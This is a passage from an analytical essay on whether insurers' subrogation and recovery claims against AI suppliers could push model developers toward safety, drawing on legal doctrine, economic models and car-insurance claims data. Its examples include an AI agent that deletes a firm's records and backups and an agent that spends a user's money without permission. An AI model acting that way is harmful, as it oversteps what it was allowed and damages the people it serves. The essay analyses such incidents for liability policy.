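# Whether insurers' recovery claims can give AI model developers safety incentives

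## How insurers pay a loss and then recover it from the party at fault

Subrogation is the right of an insurer that has paid a loss to take over the insured's claim against whoever caused it. For example, if a careless driver dents a parked car, the owner's insurer can pay for the repair and then seek the money from the driver. The practice dates from antiquity. Polinsky and Shavell (2017), in *Subrogation and the Theory of Insurance*, list it as a common feature of American property, liability, health and disability policies, and say it is about as prevalent in other countries.

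One idea is to handle harm from AI in the same way. The victim's own insurer would pay quickly, then try to recover the money from the companies that supplied the AI system, as far back as the one that trained the underlying model (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known). That company has a good deal of control over how the model behaves, so having to pay for the harm might lead it to spend more on safety. But recovering money from it takes many steps, and the attempt can fail at nearly any of them.

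### What the insurer acquires

First-party insurance, such as health, property and collision cover, pays for the policyholder's own loss. The policyholder has to show that the loss happened and that the policy covers it. Payment can be quick because nobody has to prove blame. Liability insurance, also called third-party insurance, pays what the policyholder owes to someone it has harmed. It generally pays only once the victim has shown, or the insurer has conceded, that the policyholder was legally responsible.

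A victim's own insurance and the liability insurance of the party at fault often cover the same injury. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that because victims often have health insurance already, a rule that makes AI companies pay for every injury through their liability insurers duplicates much of that cover, and customers pay for the second policy in higher prices. (Geistfeld leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, so the argument may carry some weight with courts.) Subrogation leaves both policies in place, but the victim's insurer gets its payment back and the victim does not collect twice.

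A related term is recourse, which is a claim by a party that has paid damages to recover money from another party that is partly or wholly responsible. A shop that compensates a customer for a faulty heater may have recourse against the manufacturer. If the shop's liability insurer paid the customer, the insurer takes over the shop's recourse claim by subrogation, so in practice the insurer's claim involves both.

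A subrogated insurer gets only the claim the insured had. If the insured was partly careless, the defendant can use that against the insurer. If the insured agreed to cap a supplier's liability at a year's fees, the cap applies to the insurer too, and so does a missed deadline, an arbitration clause or a settlement the insured signed. The insured may also have agreed, before any loss, to a waiver of subrogation, a contract term that gives up the claim its insurer could have taken over. Such waivers are common in leases and building contracts.

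According to Polinsky and Shavell, the insurer typically bears much or all of the cost of the lawsuit and keeps much or all of the proceeds, and it will bring some worthwhile suits that a policyholder would drop for fear of losing. This helps when a sound claim would otherwise go unpursued, but it does not help an unsound claim succeed.

### Rules against paying twice

Two legal rules decide how much there is to recover and who gets it first.

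Under the collateral source rule, a court does not subtract a victim's insurance payments from the damages. MWL's *Colorado Supreme Court Denies Doctors Efforts to Reduce Damages*, a commentary from a US law firm, describes the common-law version, under which trial courts had to exclude evidence of the insurer's payments and the plaintiff could still recover the full award. The usual justification is that a wrongdoer should not profit from the victim's prudence. Subrogation depends on the rule, because if the court did subtract the insurer's payment, there would be nothing left for the insurer to take over.

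Some American states have limited or abolished the rule, according to LSU Law, an online text from Louisiana State University. New York lets defendants offset some insurance payments, but its statute exempts payments that carry a statutory right of reimbursement. In a 2025 ruling published by the New York Courts, a judge refused for that reason to reduce damages to account for future Medicare coverage. A private insurer without such a right may recover less. The same loss can therefore lead to a full recovery in one state and a much smaller one in another.

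Under the made-whole rule, when a recovery falls short of the loss, the insured must be fully compensated before the insurer takes anything. Suppose a loss is $100, the insurer has paid $80, and a lawsuit brings in $50. The insured takes the first $20 and the insurer takes the other $30. Without the rule, an insurer with first claim on the money could take all $50. Many states apply the rule by default but let insurers override it with clear enough policy wording. Polinsky and Shavell report that courts and scholars disagree about whether insureds should share in recoveries. In their own model, giving the insured a share is best when the policy deliberately leaves part of a monetary loss uncovered.

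Insurers also have a practical reason to share what they recover with the insured. They need the insured's documents and witnesses, and LSU Law observes that plaintiffs have no incentive to cooperate in a case whose proceeds go to someone else. Some insurers accept less than full reimbursement to keep the plaintiff interested.

### The AI supply chain

Few people who suffer harm from an AI system have dealt with the company that trained the model. A model developer trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. "Frontier" developers make the most capable models. A product builder builds the model into a product, such as a customer-service chatbot or a coding assistant, and a deployer puts that product into use. The victim may be the deployer itself, its customer, or a stranger. "Upstream" means towards the developer.

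In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect a handful of AI developers to supply a large number of intermediary firms. In such a market, a single flawed model can cause losses at many deployers at once. An insurer that covers hundreds of those deployers might notice the pattern before any one of them does.

Tracing a particular loss to its source is harder. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins and Klyman (2025) describe AI supply chains as networks of outsourced models, data and tooling, and argue that these lack the modularity and redundancy that let other industries isolate and correct a failure. A carmaker can take a cracked brake disc from a wreck and read the supplier's name on it, but when a chatbot's advice causes a loss, the fault may lie in the model, in the builder's instructions to it, in the documents the deployer gave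 it, or in more than one of these.

Claims so far have tended to fall on the party that dealt directly with the victim. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible as the chatbot's deployer.

### The proposal and its partial versions

Under the proposal, the victim's first-party insurer pays promptly, without waiting for anyone to establish fault. The insurer then claims against whoever in the chain was responsible, and each party that pays can claim further upstream until the party at fault bears the cost.

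Nobody seems to have published that whole design for AI. The closest proposal is in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation on harm from AI agents, systems that carry out complex goals with little supervision. Haykel suggests that a scheme for AI agents could draw on the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which compensates victims when the polluter cannot or will not pay and then pursues the polluter for the cost. The suggestion takes up a few sentences, and the payer is an industry fund, not the victim's insurer. The losses Haykel considers include unauthorized transactions and business disruption. Some real incidents of this kind are tiny. OpenAI's agent Operator, for example, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. No ordinary insurance policy covers such a loss, so no insurer would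 have a claim against the developer.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, gives a more developed version of the second step. It proposes making a single operator liable for all the damage a high-risk AI system causes, with almost no defences. The operator is roughly the last business in contact with the victim that controls the system and profits from it. After paying, the operator could decide whether to sue others along the value chain. The victim would have one obvious defendant, and professionals would argue about causation afterwards. But the first payer is again not the victim's insurer, and the scheme covers only high-risk systems.

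Self-driving cars are the closest parallel. Weil and colleagues expect that where owners still insure these cars, their insurers will bring subrogation claims against manufacturers for defects. Britain has legislated for something similar. Goudkamp, a legal scholar, describes a 2018 Act that makes the motor insurer strictly liable for a self-driving crash and lets it bring secondary claims. The American scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose a scheme that would avoid most of these lawsuits. As Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) summarises it, manufacturers would pay federal fees, eventually based on crash frequency, and the money would reimburse personal motor insurers.

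Other writers want to avoid the chain. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues for holding frontier developers directly and exclusively liable for catastrophic AI events and requiring them to carry insurance, as the nuclear industry does with plant operators. The literature on insurers as quasi-regulators of AI is mostly about the developer's own liability insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) states this focus explicitly and treats first-party harm as a minor topic.

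The proposal has two aims, compensation and deterrence, and it can achieve one without the other. A victim whose insurer pays within a month is compensated even if the developer never learns of the loss, while a fine on the developer deters without compensating the victim. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, makes the same distinction between insurance, which determines who pays, and liability law, which determines who is responsible and why.

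Paying victims quickly can weaken deterrence. Weil and colleagues object that no-fault schemes, which pay injured people without proof that anyone was to blame, reduce the incentive to prevent injuries. Haykel worries that developers will take less care if they know a collective fund will cover the damage, and so favours keeping liability in place behind the fund. When victims are paid first, deterrence therefore has to come from the recovery claims. Bertolini does not rely on this deterrence. The study finds no evidence that European product liability law has increased investment in safety, and it justifies its single-operator rule mainly by the need to compensate victims.

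### A $400,000 loss

In a hypothetical case, a small surveying firm subscribes to an AI agent that manages its files. A software company, the product builder, made the agent using a frontier developer's model. An employee tells the agent to free up storage space, and it deletes years of client records and then the backups. Reconstructing the records and making up for the lost work costs $400,000. The firm's policy covers data loss with a $50,000 deductible (the part of a loss the policyholder bears), so the insurer pays $350,000.

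The insurer may instead pay nothing. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wave of policy exclusions for AI. If the firm's policy has one, the firm bears the full $400,000 loss and has to bring any lawsuit itself.

An insurer that has paid must decide whether suing is worth the cost. In Polinsky and Shavell's notation, a suit has positive expected value when *qh* exceeds *k*, where *q* is the chance of winning, *h* the award and *k* the cost of suing. Suppose the case would cost $150,000, mostly for technical experts. If the insurer has a 30% chance of recovering its $350,000, it expects to recover $105,000 and doesn't sue. At 50% it expects $175,000, so it sues the builder.

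The insurer then checks the subscription agreement. A waiver of subrogation in the agreement bars the claim. If the agreement only caps the builder's liability at twelve months' fees, say $9,000, the claim is still allowed, but no insurer would pursue so small a sum.

If the agreement has neither, the insurer needs a ground in tort law, the law of civil wrongs outside contract. Tort law deals mostly with physical harm, and deleted records are an intangible loss. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter post by Dean Ball, gives this focus on physical harm as one reason software developers have been hard to sue, though Ball thinks the protection is weakening. Weil and colleagues point out that product liability may not apply if the agent counts as a service. For negligence, the insurer must identify a precaution that a reasonable builder would have taken, which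 they expect to be difficult while preventing AI failures remains an unsolved technical problem. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the insurance scholar Anat Lior sees difficulties with both foreseeability and causation. This insurer has a better argument than most, because asking for confirmation before deleting backups is an obvious precaution that takes little effort.

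The builder replies that the firm gave the agent administrator rights over its only backups. Most states reduce damages by the plaintiff's share of fault, while a few still bar the claim if the plaintiff was at fault at all. The two sides settle for $300,000. In a state that follows the made-whole rule, the firm takes the first $50,000 and the insurer takes the remaining $250,000. This assumes that the builder can pay. A start-up with little cash and no liability insurance is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could order. The recovery would be limited to what the start-up could pay, and damages beyond that amount would not deter it.

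After paying, the builder can try to recover the money from the developer if their contract allows it. It must show that a fault in the model caused the loss, rather than the builder's own instructions or permission settings. Bertolini gives the example of a driver with an AI-controlled prosthetic arm who dies in a crash. The driver may have made a mistake, the arm may have misread a nerve signal, or someone may have maintained the arm badly, and finding out which is slow and expensive. The builder may also prefer not to sue a supplier whose model its product depends on. The firm's insurer could have sued the developer directly, but it would have had to prove the same thing.

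Say the builder does sue, and the developer pays it $120,000. Leaving legal costs aside, the $400,000 falls as follows, depending on how far the claim gets:

| How far the claim gets | Firm bears | Firm's insurer bears | Builder bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy excludes AI, firm does not sue | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Insurer pays, does not sue | $50,000 | $350,000 | $0 | $0 |
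| Builder settles, no recourse | $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Builder recovers from developer | $0 | $100,000 | $180,000 | $120,000 |

The firm does nearly as well in the second row as in the fourth, but the developer pays only in the fourth. There it pays $120,000, or 30% of the harm, a share called the pass-through rate. Even 30% may overstate the developer's own loss. If it has liability insurance, its insurer pays most of the $120,000, and that cost reaches the developer mainly through experience rating, the practice of setting a policyholder's premium by its own past claims.

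## What economic models say about subrogation and safety incentives

Economists have rarely studied subrogation. Polinsky and Shavell, who finished their paper in 2018, knew of only three earlier publications that modelled it, and only one of those was mainly about whether the people who cause accidents take more care. None of the three is about AI, but they are useful here because together they explain when an insurer has reason to sue and what the defendant then has reason to change.

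### Why insurers sue when victims would not

Polinsky and Shavell's full model adds a variable *p*, the probability of an accident, to the three already in use, which are the chance of winning a suit *q*, the award *h* and the cost of suing *k*. The model assumes that the award equals the harm and that no suits settle. It also assumes that the policyholder is risk-averse, and so would prefer a certain $50 to a coin flip for $100. The insurer is not risk-averse, and it charges a premium that just covers its expected costs.

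Suppose the insurer has paid for a $100,000 harm, but the policy leaves the right to sue with the victim. A suit costs $20,000 and has a 30% chance of winning, so its expected gain is $10,000. But the victim has a 70% chance of losing $20,000, and many people would refuse that bet. Under logarithmic utility, a standard formula for moderate risk aversion, someone with total wealth of $50,000 does better to drop the suit, while someone with $100,000 does better to sue. Polinsky and Shavell prove more generally that the victim sues only if the expected gain, *qh* − *k*, exceeds a threshold that is always greater than zero.

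If the insurer holds the claim instead, it sues whenever *qh* exceeds *k*, because it handles many such cases and only the average matters to it. The expected profit lowers the premium from *ph* to *ph* − *p*(*qh* − *k*). If the chance of an accident is 1%, the premium falls from $1,000 to $900, so the policyholder gets a certain $100 in place of a risky lawsuit. The best contract in this basic version pays the whole loss and gives the policyholder none of the award.

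The insurer has less incentive to sue when the policyholder gets a share *s* of the award, because it then compares *q*(*h* − *s*) with *k*. If the cost of the suit rises to $25,000, an insurer that keeps the whole award has an expected recovery of $30,000 and sues, but one that must give the policyholder $20,000 of any award has an expected recovery of $24,000 and doesn't. A rule that favors policyholders, such as the made-whole rule, can therefore let the defendant escape liability.

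Courts also generally let a subrogated insurer recover only the kinds of loss it insured, which excludes pain and suffering. Polinsky and Shavell think this limit hurts policyholders, since most would prefer a lower premium to compensation for pain. The limit can also weaken deterrence, because the defendant pays for pain and suffering only if the victim also sues.

This analysis concerns the best insurance contract and does not model how careful injurers are. Accidents caused by other people happen at a fixed rate, and nobody in the model decides how safe to make a product. Polinsky and Shavell note at the end that subrogation leads to more lawsuits, which increase both deterrence and legal costs, and they leave it to others to weigh the two.

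In the model, the extra lawsuits an injurer would face are those whose expected recovery exceeds their cost, but by too little for a risk-averse victim to sue. Where *qh* is below *k*, the insurer wouldn't sue either, as with the surveying firm's insurer at a 30% chance of winning.

Insurers might bring claims that individual businesses would not, because they can pool many small losses. Polinsky and Shavell also expect insurers to litigate more cheaply than individuals, partly because they have already gathered much of the evidence in handling the claim. Suppose a flaw in one model costs each of 200 businesses $5,000, and proving the flaw costs $150,000 but the same proof serves every claim. At a 30% chance of success, each claim is worth $1,500, so no business would sue alone. An insurer that covers all 200 would sue because it would expect to recover $300,000, but one that covers 50 would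 expect only $75,000 and would not. The gain therefore depends on how concentrated the insurance market is.

The extra suits may also protect people who have no insurance. *The Multiplication Effect of Legal Insurance* (De Mot, Depoorter and Faure, 2016) makes this argument about policies that pay a plaintiff's legal expenses. A careless person cannot tell beforehand which potential victims hold such a policy, so the chance that some do raises the expected cost of carelessness towards everyone. The same should hold for subrogation when the injurer and the victim are strangers. The argument is weaker for AI sold by contract, because a supplier knows which customers have signed waivers.

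### Models that include the injurer's care

Gomez and Penalva (2015), in *Tort reform and the theory of coordinating tort and insurance*, model both the injurer's precautions and the victim's decision to buy insurance. They compare three ways of treating a victim who has already collected from an insurer. Suppose the harm is $100 and the insurer has paid $80. Under the collateral source rule without subrogation, the injurer pays $100 and the victim keeps both payments. If the court deducts the insurance payment from damages, the injurer pays $20. Under subrogation, the injurer pays $100, of which $80 goes to the insurer.

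Gomez and Penalva find that when strict liability works imperfectly, deduction gives the injurer less incentive to take care than either alternative does, and that only subrogation can also give victims the right incentive to insure. If liability worked perfectly, victims would have little need for their own insurance, so the choice among these rules would not matter. Under an imperfect negligence rule, deduction can remove the injurer's incentive to take precautions entirely, because a victim may do best to buy full insurance and not sue.

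That is a good argument for subrogation over deduction, but a weaker one for subrogation over the plain collateral source rule, where the injurer also pays $100. Subrogation can deter more than that rule only if it leads to more suits, and Gomez and Penalva, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, set the cost of litigation to zero in their model. If suing is free, every victim sues, and insurers have no additional suits to bring. Polinsky and Shavell's own model includes litigation costs but not care. A model with both would be more useful for analyzing AI.

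Both papers also assume a defendant who can pay. *Subrogation and Insolvency* (Sykes, 2001) considers a judgment-proof injurer and a victim whose insurance covered only part of the loss. Using simple models of the best insurance contract, Sykes shows that policyholders are often better off if the made-whole rule is reversed so that the insurer collects first. Sykes concludes that courts should not override policy terms that give the insurer this priority.

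Polinsky and Shavell dispute Sykes's assumptions. Sykes assumes, for example, that paying a policyholder a share of an award costs the insurer as much in administration as paying an ordinary claim. They seem to be right on that point, because the court has already checked the loss and the insurer only has to send a cheque. But the order of payment also affects deterrence, whichever side is right about contracts.

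Suppose an injurer with $50 causes a $100 loss, of which insurance covers $80. A suit costs $20 and has an even chance of success. If the victim is paid first, a win gives the victim $20 and the insurer $30. Their expected recoveries are $10 and $15, both less than the cost of a suit, so neither sues. If the insurer is paid first, its expected recovery is $25, so it sues. A successful suit would take $50 from the injurer under either rule, but a suit is only worth bringing under the insurer-first rule. The order of payment matters more for small product builders than for the largest developers, whose ability to pay is a separate question.

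### A formula for the pass-through rate

The models treat one accident and one lawsuit. For a rough idea of what a developer would pay across all the harm its models cause, the steps can go into a single product:

pass-through rate = share of harm that is insured and paid × share of payments pursued × chance of success × share recovered on success

Suppose that insurers pay for 60% of the harm, pursue 30% of what they pay, succeed half the time, and collect 80% of the sum when they succeed. Then

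0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.072

or about 7 cents for every dollar of harm. These values are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic. As a comparison from a mature line of business, a study that Polinsky and Shavell cite put car insurers' subrogation income at 27% of what they paid for collisions.

The result is small because the four factors multiply. Even if each were 0.9, the developer would pay only 66 cents per dollar. With the assumed values, pursuing more claims would increase this amount the most. The developer would pay 24 cents per dollar if insurers sought to recover everything they paid out, about 14 if they won every case they brought, 12 if all harm were insured, and 9 if they recovered the full amount in every case they won.

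Those figures overstate the benefit of suing more often, because insurers presumably start with their strongest cases and would be less likely to win the additional ones. Each factor must also be an average, weighted by claim value, over the claims that reached that stage, because a few large claims may turn out quite differently from many small ones.

For bodily injury, even 60% coverage may be a high estimate. In *Strengthening the Power of Health Care Insurers to Regulate Medical Device Risks*, Rosenberg and Adediran use figures from 2002 in which monetary and non-monetary losses each make up about half of tort recoveries. Insurance does not cover the non-monetary half, so a health insurer that paid every medical bill and all lost wages could still claim only about half of the damages.

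The other three factors depend heavily on contracts and records. An insurer's claim against an AI vendor depends on the liability cap and on which records the vendor will hand over after an incident, according to *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a framework for reconstructing losses that involve AI. A low cap reduces the amount recovered and therefore the number of claims worth pursuing, so one clause in a procurement contract can shrink several factors at once. Missing records reduce the chance that a claim succeeds.

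The formula also assumes that the insurer claims directly against the developer. If the insurer instead recovers from the product builder, who must then seek recourse from the developer, the last three factors apply twice. With the same assumed values for the second claim, the developer pays 0.072 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, which is less than one cent per dollar. The surveying firm's developer paid 30% of the loss because its case was one of the few in which the claims reached the developer.

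### What the formula leaves out

A developer's real cost would be higher than 7 cents. Victims can sue for whatever their insurance did not cover, including deductibles and pain and suffering, and a court may add punitive damages. The developer also pays its lawyers whether it wins or loses. With the assumed values, insurers file claims for 18% of all harm (0.6 × 0.3). If defending those claims cost a fifth of the amount claimed, that alone would add 3.6 cents per dollar of harm, about half of what insurers recover.

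This kind of spending may not make anything safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, warns that insurers and policyholders seeking to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and conceal what an investigation finds to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It points to signs of this in cyber insurance. A developer facing more recovery claims could test its models better, but it could also tighten its terms of service, which is cheaper.

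Reputation is another omission, and it works partly through prices. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. The firms add their own safety work and compete for customers. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest, because a safer model saves the firms money and they will pay more for it. But it may invest too little, because the bargaining leaves the firms with part of the gain. Tsoy finds a similar outcome in an extension where the provider is liable for accidents.

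So a developer can still have an incentive to improve safety when the pass-through rate is zero, because it may lose business if its model deletes files. Tsoy's economic model covers routine errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes, and its mechanism works only if the developer's customers feel the losses. If a third party is harmed and that party's insurer absorbs the loss, no customer has a reason to pay more for a safer model.

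The developer's own liability insurance can weaken this incentive. If a policy covered 90% of the recoveries and the premium never changed, the 7.2 cents would shrink to 0.7. With strong experience rating, the developer would still bear most of the cost through higher premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a contest between moral hazard, meaning the weaker reason to take care once someone else bears the loss, and the insurer's efforts to counteract it through deductibles, individual pricing and monitoring. The paper predicts that insurers will add least where markets already discipline the seller, as they do for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own buyers. Most ordinary recovery claims would probably involve losses of these kinds.

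### Negligence and strict liability at the same rate

If a developer pays 7.2 cents of each dollar of harm, its safety incentive depends on the liability rule and is not necessarily 7.2% of the right incentive.

Suppose a developer's models cause $100 million of harm a year, and a precaution costing $10 million a year would reduce that to $40 million. The developer should take the precaution, because it prevents $60 million of harm for $10 million. Under strict liability, the developer owes its pass-through share of any harm that occurs, even if it was careful, so the precaution saves it that share of $60 million. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution is not at fault and owes nothing, so it saves its share of the full $100 million.

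| Pass-through rate | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the developer spend the $10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | $4.3 million | $7.2 million | No |
| 12% | $7.2 million | $12 million | Only under negligence |
| 20% | $12 million | $20 million | Yes, under either rule |

A low recovery rate creates a stronger safety incentive under negligence than under strict liability, because a little extra care eliminates the whole liability. But assuming the same rate under both rules overstates negligence's advantage, since an insurer that has to prove fault will win less often than one that has to prove only causation. If the need to prove fault halves the chance of success, a 20% rate under strict liability becomes 10% under negligence. The developer would then save $12 million under strict liability and only break even under negligence. Courts also make mistakes,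 and a careful developer that still loses some cases benefits less from its care.

A larger problem is that negligence rewards only the precautions a court would think to ask about. Rosenberg and Adediran argue that courts cannot easily find out whether a medical device maker did enough research, ran the right studies or hired the right people, and that strict liability avoids the inquiry by leaving those decisions to the manufacturer. Strict liability also gives the manufacturer a reason to sell less of a product that is dangerous however carefully it is made. The same reasoning applies to frontier AI developers, whose most valuable safety work may be research into methods that are not yet standard. Strict liability gives them some reward for that research where negligence gives none, but at a 7.2% rate the research must prevent nearly $14 of harm for every dollar spent to break even.

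### Insurers that expect their money back

Rosenberg and Adediran object more directly that subrogation weakens health insurers' incentive to prevent injuries. Health insurers decide which devices they will cover and buy, and they see injuries across thousands of patients, so they could steer the market away from dangerous products. They have a reason to do so because they pay for the injuries, but they will try less hard if they expect to recover part of their costs through subrogation. Rosenberg and Adediran estimate that insurers avoid "well over half" of the cost of accidents because they recover some of it through subrogation and never cover non-monetary losses.

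They propose making manufacturers strictly liable, on proof of causation alone, with the damages paid to the US Treasury. The manufacturer would face the full cost and the insurer would get nothing back, so both would have reason to prevent injuries. The Food and Drug Administration would first confirm that the device caused the harm, and the Justice Department would then bring the claim or auction it to private lawyers.

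The objection is weaker for AI, at least for now. A health insurer chooses which pacemakers to pay for, but a property insurer has little say in which language model its policyholder's software runs on. Recoveries would also be small. Under the assumed values, the insurer pays 60 cents of each dollar of harm and recovers 7.2 cents before legal costs. This reduces its loss by at most 12%, so it keeps nearly all of its incentive to prevent harm. That incentive would fall substantially only if insurers recovered much more, and developers would then be paying much more too. This looks like a good trade, since the developer can change the model and the insurer cannot.

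The result could differ for business insurance, because an insurer that covers a company's losses from AI agents can ask which agents the company uses, refuse to cover some of them, or require backups. It would have less reason to do this if it could recover much of its payout from the developer.

### Premiums that ignore the product

*The First-Party Insurance Externality* (Hanson and Logue, 1990) explains why first-party insurance premiums seldom steer people toward safer products. If a risky AI product raised its users' premiums, they would switch to a safer one, which would discipline developers without lawsuits. But Hanson and Logue examined policies and interviewed people in the industry, and found that insurers made almost no effort to charge by the products people use, except perhaps in car insurance. Some asked about smoking or hang gliding, but even they charged an occasional smoker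 of a light brand the same as someone who smoked four packs a day.

Their example is a can of tuna that carries ten cents of expected accident costs. An insurer could ask customers how many cans they plan to eat and charge $10 for a hundred, but customers would understate the number and the insurer could not afford to check. A liable manufacturer can instead add ten cents to the price of each can. An insurer that discovers which lawnmower is dangerous also has to reveal it by offering a discount on the safer one, and competitors can copy the discount without paying for the research.

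Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Health and disability insurers do not adjust premiums for exposure to AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid risky products or demand safer ones. Logue concludes that manufacturers and deployers should bear the cost of all physical injuries from AI, regardless of fault, under a federal statute modelled on workers' compensation. Logue rejects this approach for financial advice because the remaining risk is market risk, which affects everyone at once and which nobody can insure.

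This is an argument both against subrogation and for it. The victim's insurer will not give the victim a useful signal, so it cannot create deterrence by itself. But that makes the recovery claim more important, since it is one of the few ways to return the cost to the developer. Logue's statute would displace state tort claims for the injuries it covers, so health insurers would have no claims to take over unless the statute gave them a right of reimbursement.

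The argument is also weaker for businesses than for consumers. Developers commonly charge for their models by the token (a unit of text a few characters long), so a company's invoices show how much it uses each model. Health insurers have no comparable record of how much tuna their policyholders eat. Insurers would still need to find out which models are more dangerous, and competitors might copy their findings.

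### Paying for the same injury twice

Geistfeld's complaint about duplicate cover implies that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, even if it made AI safer than negligence liability does. This would happen if the safety gain were worth less than the extra cost of insurance.

Subrogation removes part of this duplication, because the health insurer's recoveries go towards lower premiums. Customers pay more for the product but get some of that back through cheaper health insurance. Abraham, in *Twenty-First Century Insurance and Loss Distribution in Tort Law*, goes further and would let people transfer their entire legal claims to their own insurers in return for lower premiums or broader cover.

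Subrogation does, however, add a second round of administration. After one insurer adjusts the victim's claim, two sets of lawyers argue over whether another insurer should reimburse it. Rosenberg and Adediran put the overhead of compensation through the tort system at a dollar or more for every dollar recovered. Disputes between two companies may well be cheaper, particularly if the companies settle claims in bulk. Gomez and Penalva accept that deducting insurance payments from damages looks much cheaper to run than subrogation, but they give reasons to doubt that the saving is as large as it seems.

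For the developer with $100 million of annual harm, a 7.2% pass-through rate means that insurers recover $7.2 million. At the dollar-for-dollar figure, all parties together spend another $7.2 million on the recovery process. The developer does not take the $10 million precaution under either rule, so this spending does not improve safety. At a 12% rate under negligence, the developer takes the precaution and harm falls by $60 million. A court that judges fault correctly then awards insurers no further recoveries.

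## Claims records: how often insurers recover, from whom and at what cost

The values in the pass-through formula were guesses, but some can be checked against records from older kinds of insurance. American car insurers get back between a tenth and a quarter of what they pay for collisions, while American health insurers get back about a quarter of one percent of what they pay for care. Workers' compensation, which covers employees hurt on the job, has detailed records of individual claims but no good public figure for the overall rate. No public source in any of the three fields seems to give the share of recoveries that comes from manufacturers, the nearest equivalent to a model developer.

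### Car insurance

The 27% recovery rate that Polinsky and Shavell cite for collision cover goes back to *Money machine*, a short trade article by Tzankova, Rosenberg and Perry (2015). It reports that standard insurers recover "up to 27%" of what they pay for collisions, so the figure looks more like a maximum than an average. The figure comes from a benchmarking study by the National Association of Subrogation Professionals (NASP), the trade body for people who handle insurers' recovery claims. For "nonstandard" insurers, which cover drivers that other companies consider too risky, the figure is 14.5%. A study from the 1990s put a high-performing insurer at about 24% and the average at about 11.5%.

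The article gives no sample size for these figures. One of its authors worked for a company that funds lawsuits, and the other two were law firm partners, so all three had a reason to present recovery as a growing business. A range of roughly 11% to 27% seems safer than the single number.

The denominator is everything the insurers paid for collisions, including crashes that the policyholder caused and crashes into trees, for which nobody else owes anything. If other drivers caused half of the losses by value, an insurer that recovered 27% of all its payments would have recovered 54% of the recoverable amount. Tzankova and colleagues also report that insurers miss an opportunity to recover in about 15% of the files they close.

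How much insurers recover also depends on whether they choose to claim. Dutch insurers had agreements to waive or limit claims against each other for some kinds of loss, such as certain fires. The association behind the agreements covered 95% of Dutch insurers and allowed a wider range of claims only from 2014. In Britain the loser of a lawsuit pays the winner's costs. According to Tzankova and colleagues, this discourages insurers from suing unless the defendant has insurance, the claim is large relative to its cost and the risk of losing is low. A claim against an AI company might meet the first two conditions, but the third would be hard to meet.

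### Arbitration for a $50 fee

American car insurers can afford to pursue small claims because they have a cheap alternative to court. In 1943 a group of claims managers in New York agreed to arbitrate disputes over car damage among themselves. The arrangement went nationwide in the 1950s and grew into Arbitration Forums, a non-profit organisation that now has over 5,100 members, according to the guide to its rules (Arbitration Forums, 2025).

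After paying for a repair, an insurer sends a demand to the other driver's insurer. If the two disagree about who was at fault or the amount, the first insurer files for arbitration. Members of Arbitration Forums give up the right to sue each other over disputes covered by its agreement, which for car and property damage means claims of up to $100,000, according to its rules. The arbitrators are experienced claims staff from the member companies. Arbitration Forums' *Fee Schedule Changes* (2026) lists a member filing fee of $50 per vehicle or injured person, up from $42 before July 2026 and due to reach $60 in January 2027.

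Arbitration Forums' *About Us* page lists 1.1 million disputes and 2.3 million demands in 2025, worth almost $27 billion. That averages about $7,900 per dispute or demand, so a $50 fee is about 0.6% of the amount at stake. The $27 billion is what insurers claimed, not what they collected, and the fee does not include the time their staff spend on each file.

In 2008 the organisation resolved nearly 500,000 disputes worth more than $2.4 billion, and it said that it saved insurers over $700 million a year in litigation costs (Insurance Journal, 2009). This gives a rough estimate of what the same disputes would cost in court: about $1,400 on an average dispute of $4,800, or 29% of the amount in dispute. Both this estimate and an earlier one, that each dollar spent on arbitration in 2001 returned $20.63 (Insurance Journal, 2003), come from the organisation that sells the service. Even if the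 true saving were half the 2008 figure, many of these claims would hardly be worth a lawsuit.

More than 80% of the disputes in 2007 involved car collisions, according to Claims Journal (2008), and the insurers usually disagreed about which policyholder was at fault and by how much. Neither the NASP benchmarks nor the arbitration totals show how much was recovered from other drivers' insurers and how much from vehicle manufacturers. Presumably nearly all the money comes from other drivers' insurers, but nobody seems to have published the split.

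Manufacturers can also join the system. Watts Water Technologies, a maker of plumbing parts, had signed the property agreement by October 2012, when a toilet connector allegedly malfunctioned and flooded part of a New York home. The homeowner's insurer, State Farm, paid $19,266.98 and sued Watts in August 2015. Watts asked for arbitration and lost. *State Farm Fire & Cas. Ins. Co. v Watts Water Tech., Inc* (2017), decided by the Appellate Term, Second Department, explains that Arbitration Forums had amended the agreement, effective January 2015, so that no member has to arbitrate a claim over a defective product unless it consents in writing. The ruling came more than five years after the leak and decided only that the case could stay in court.

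### The lien in workers' compensation

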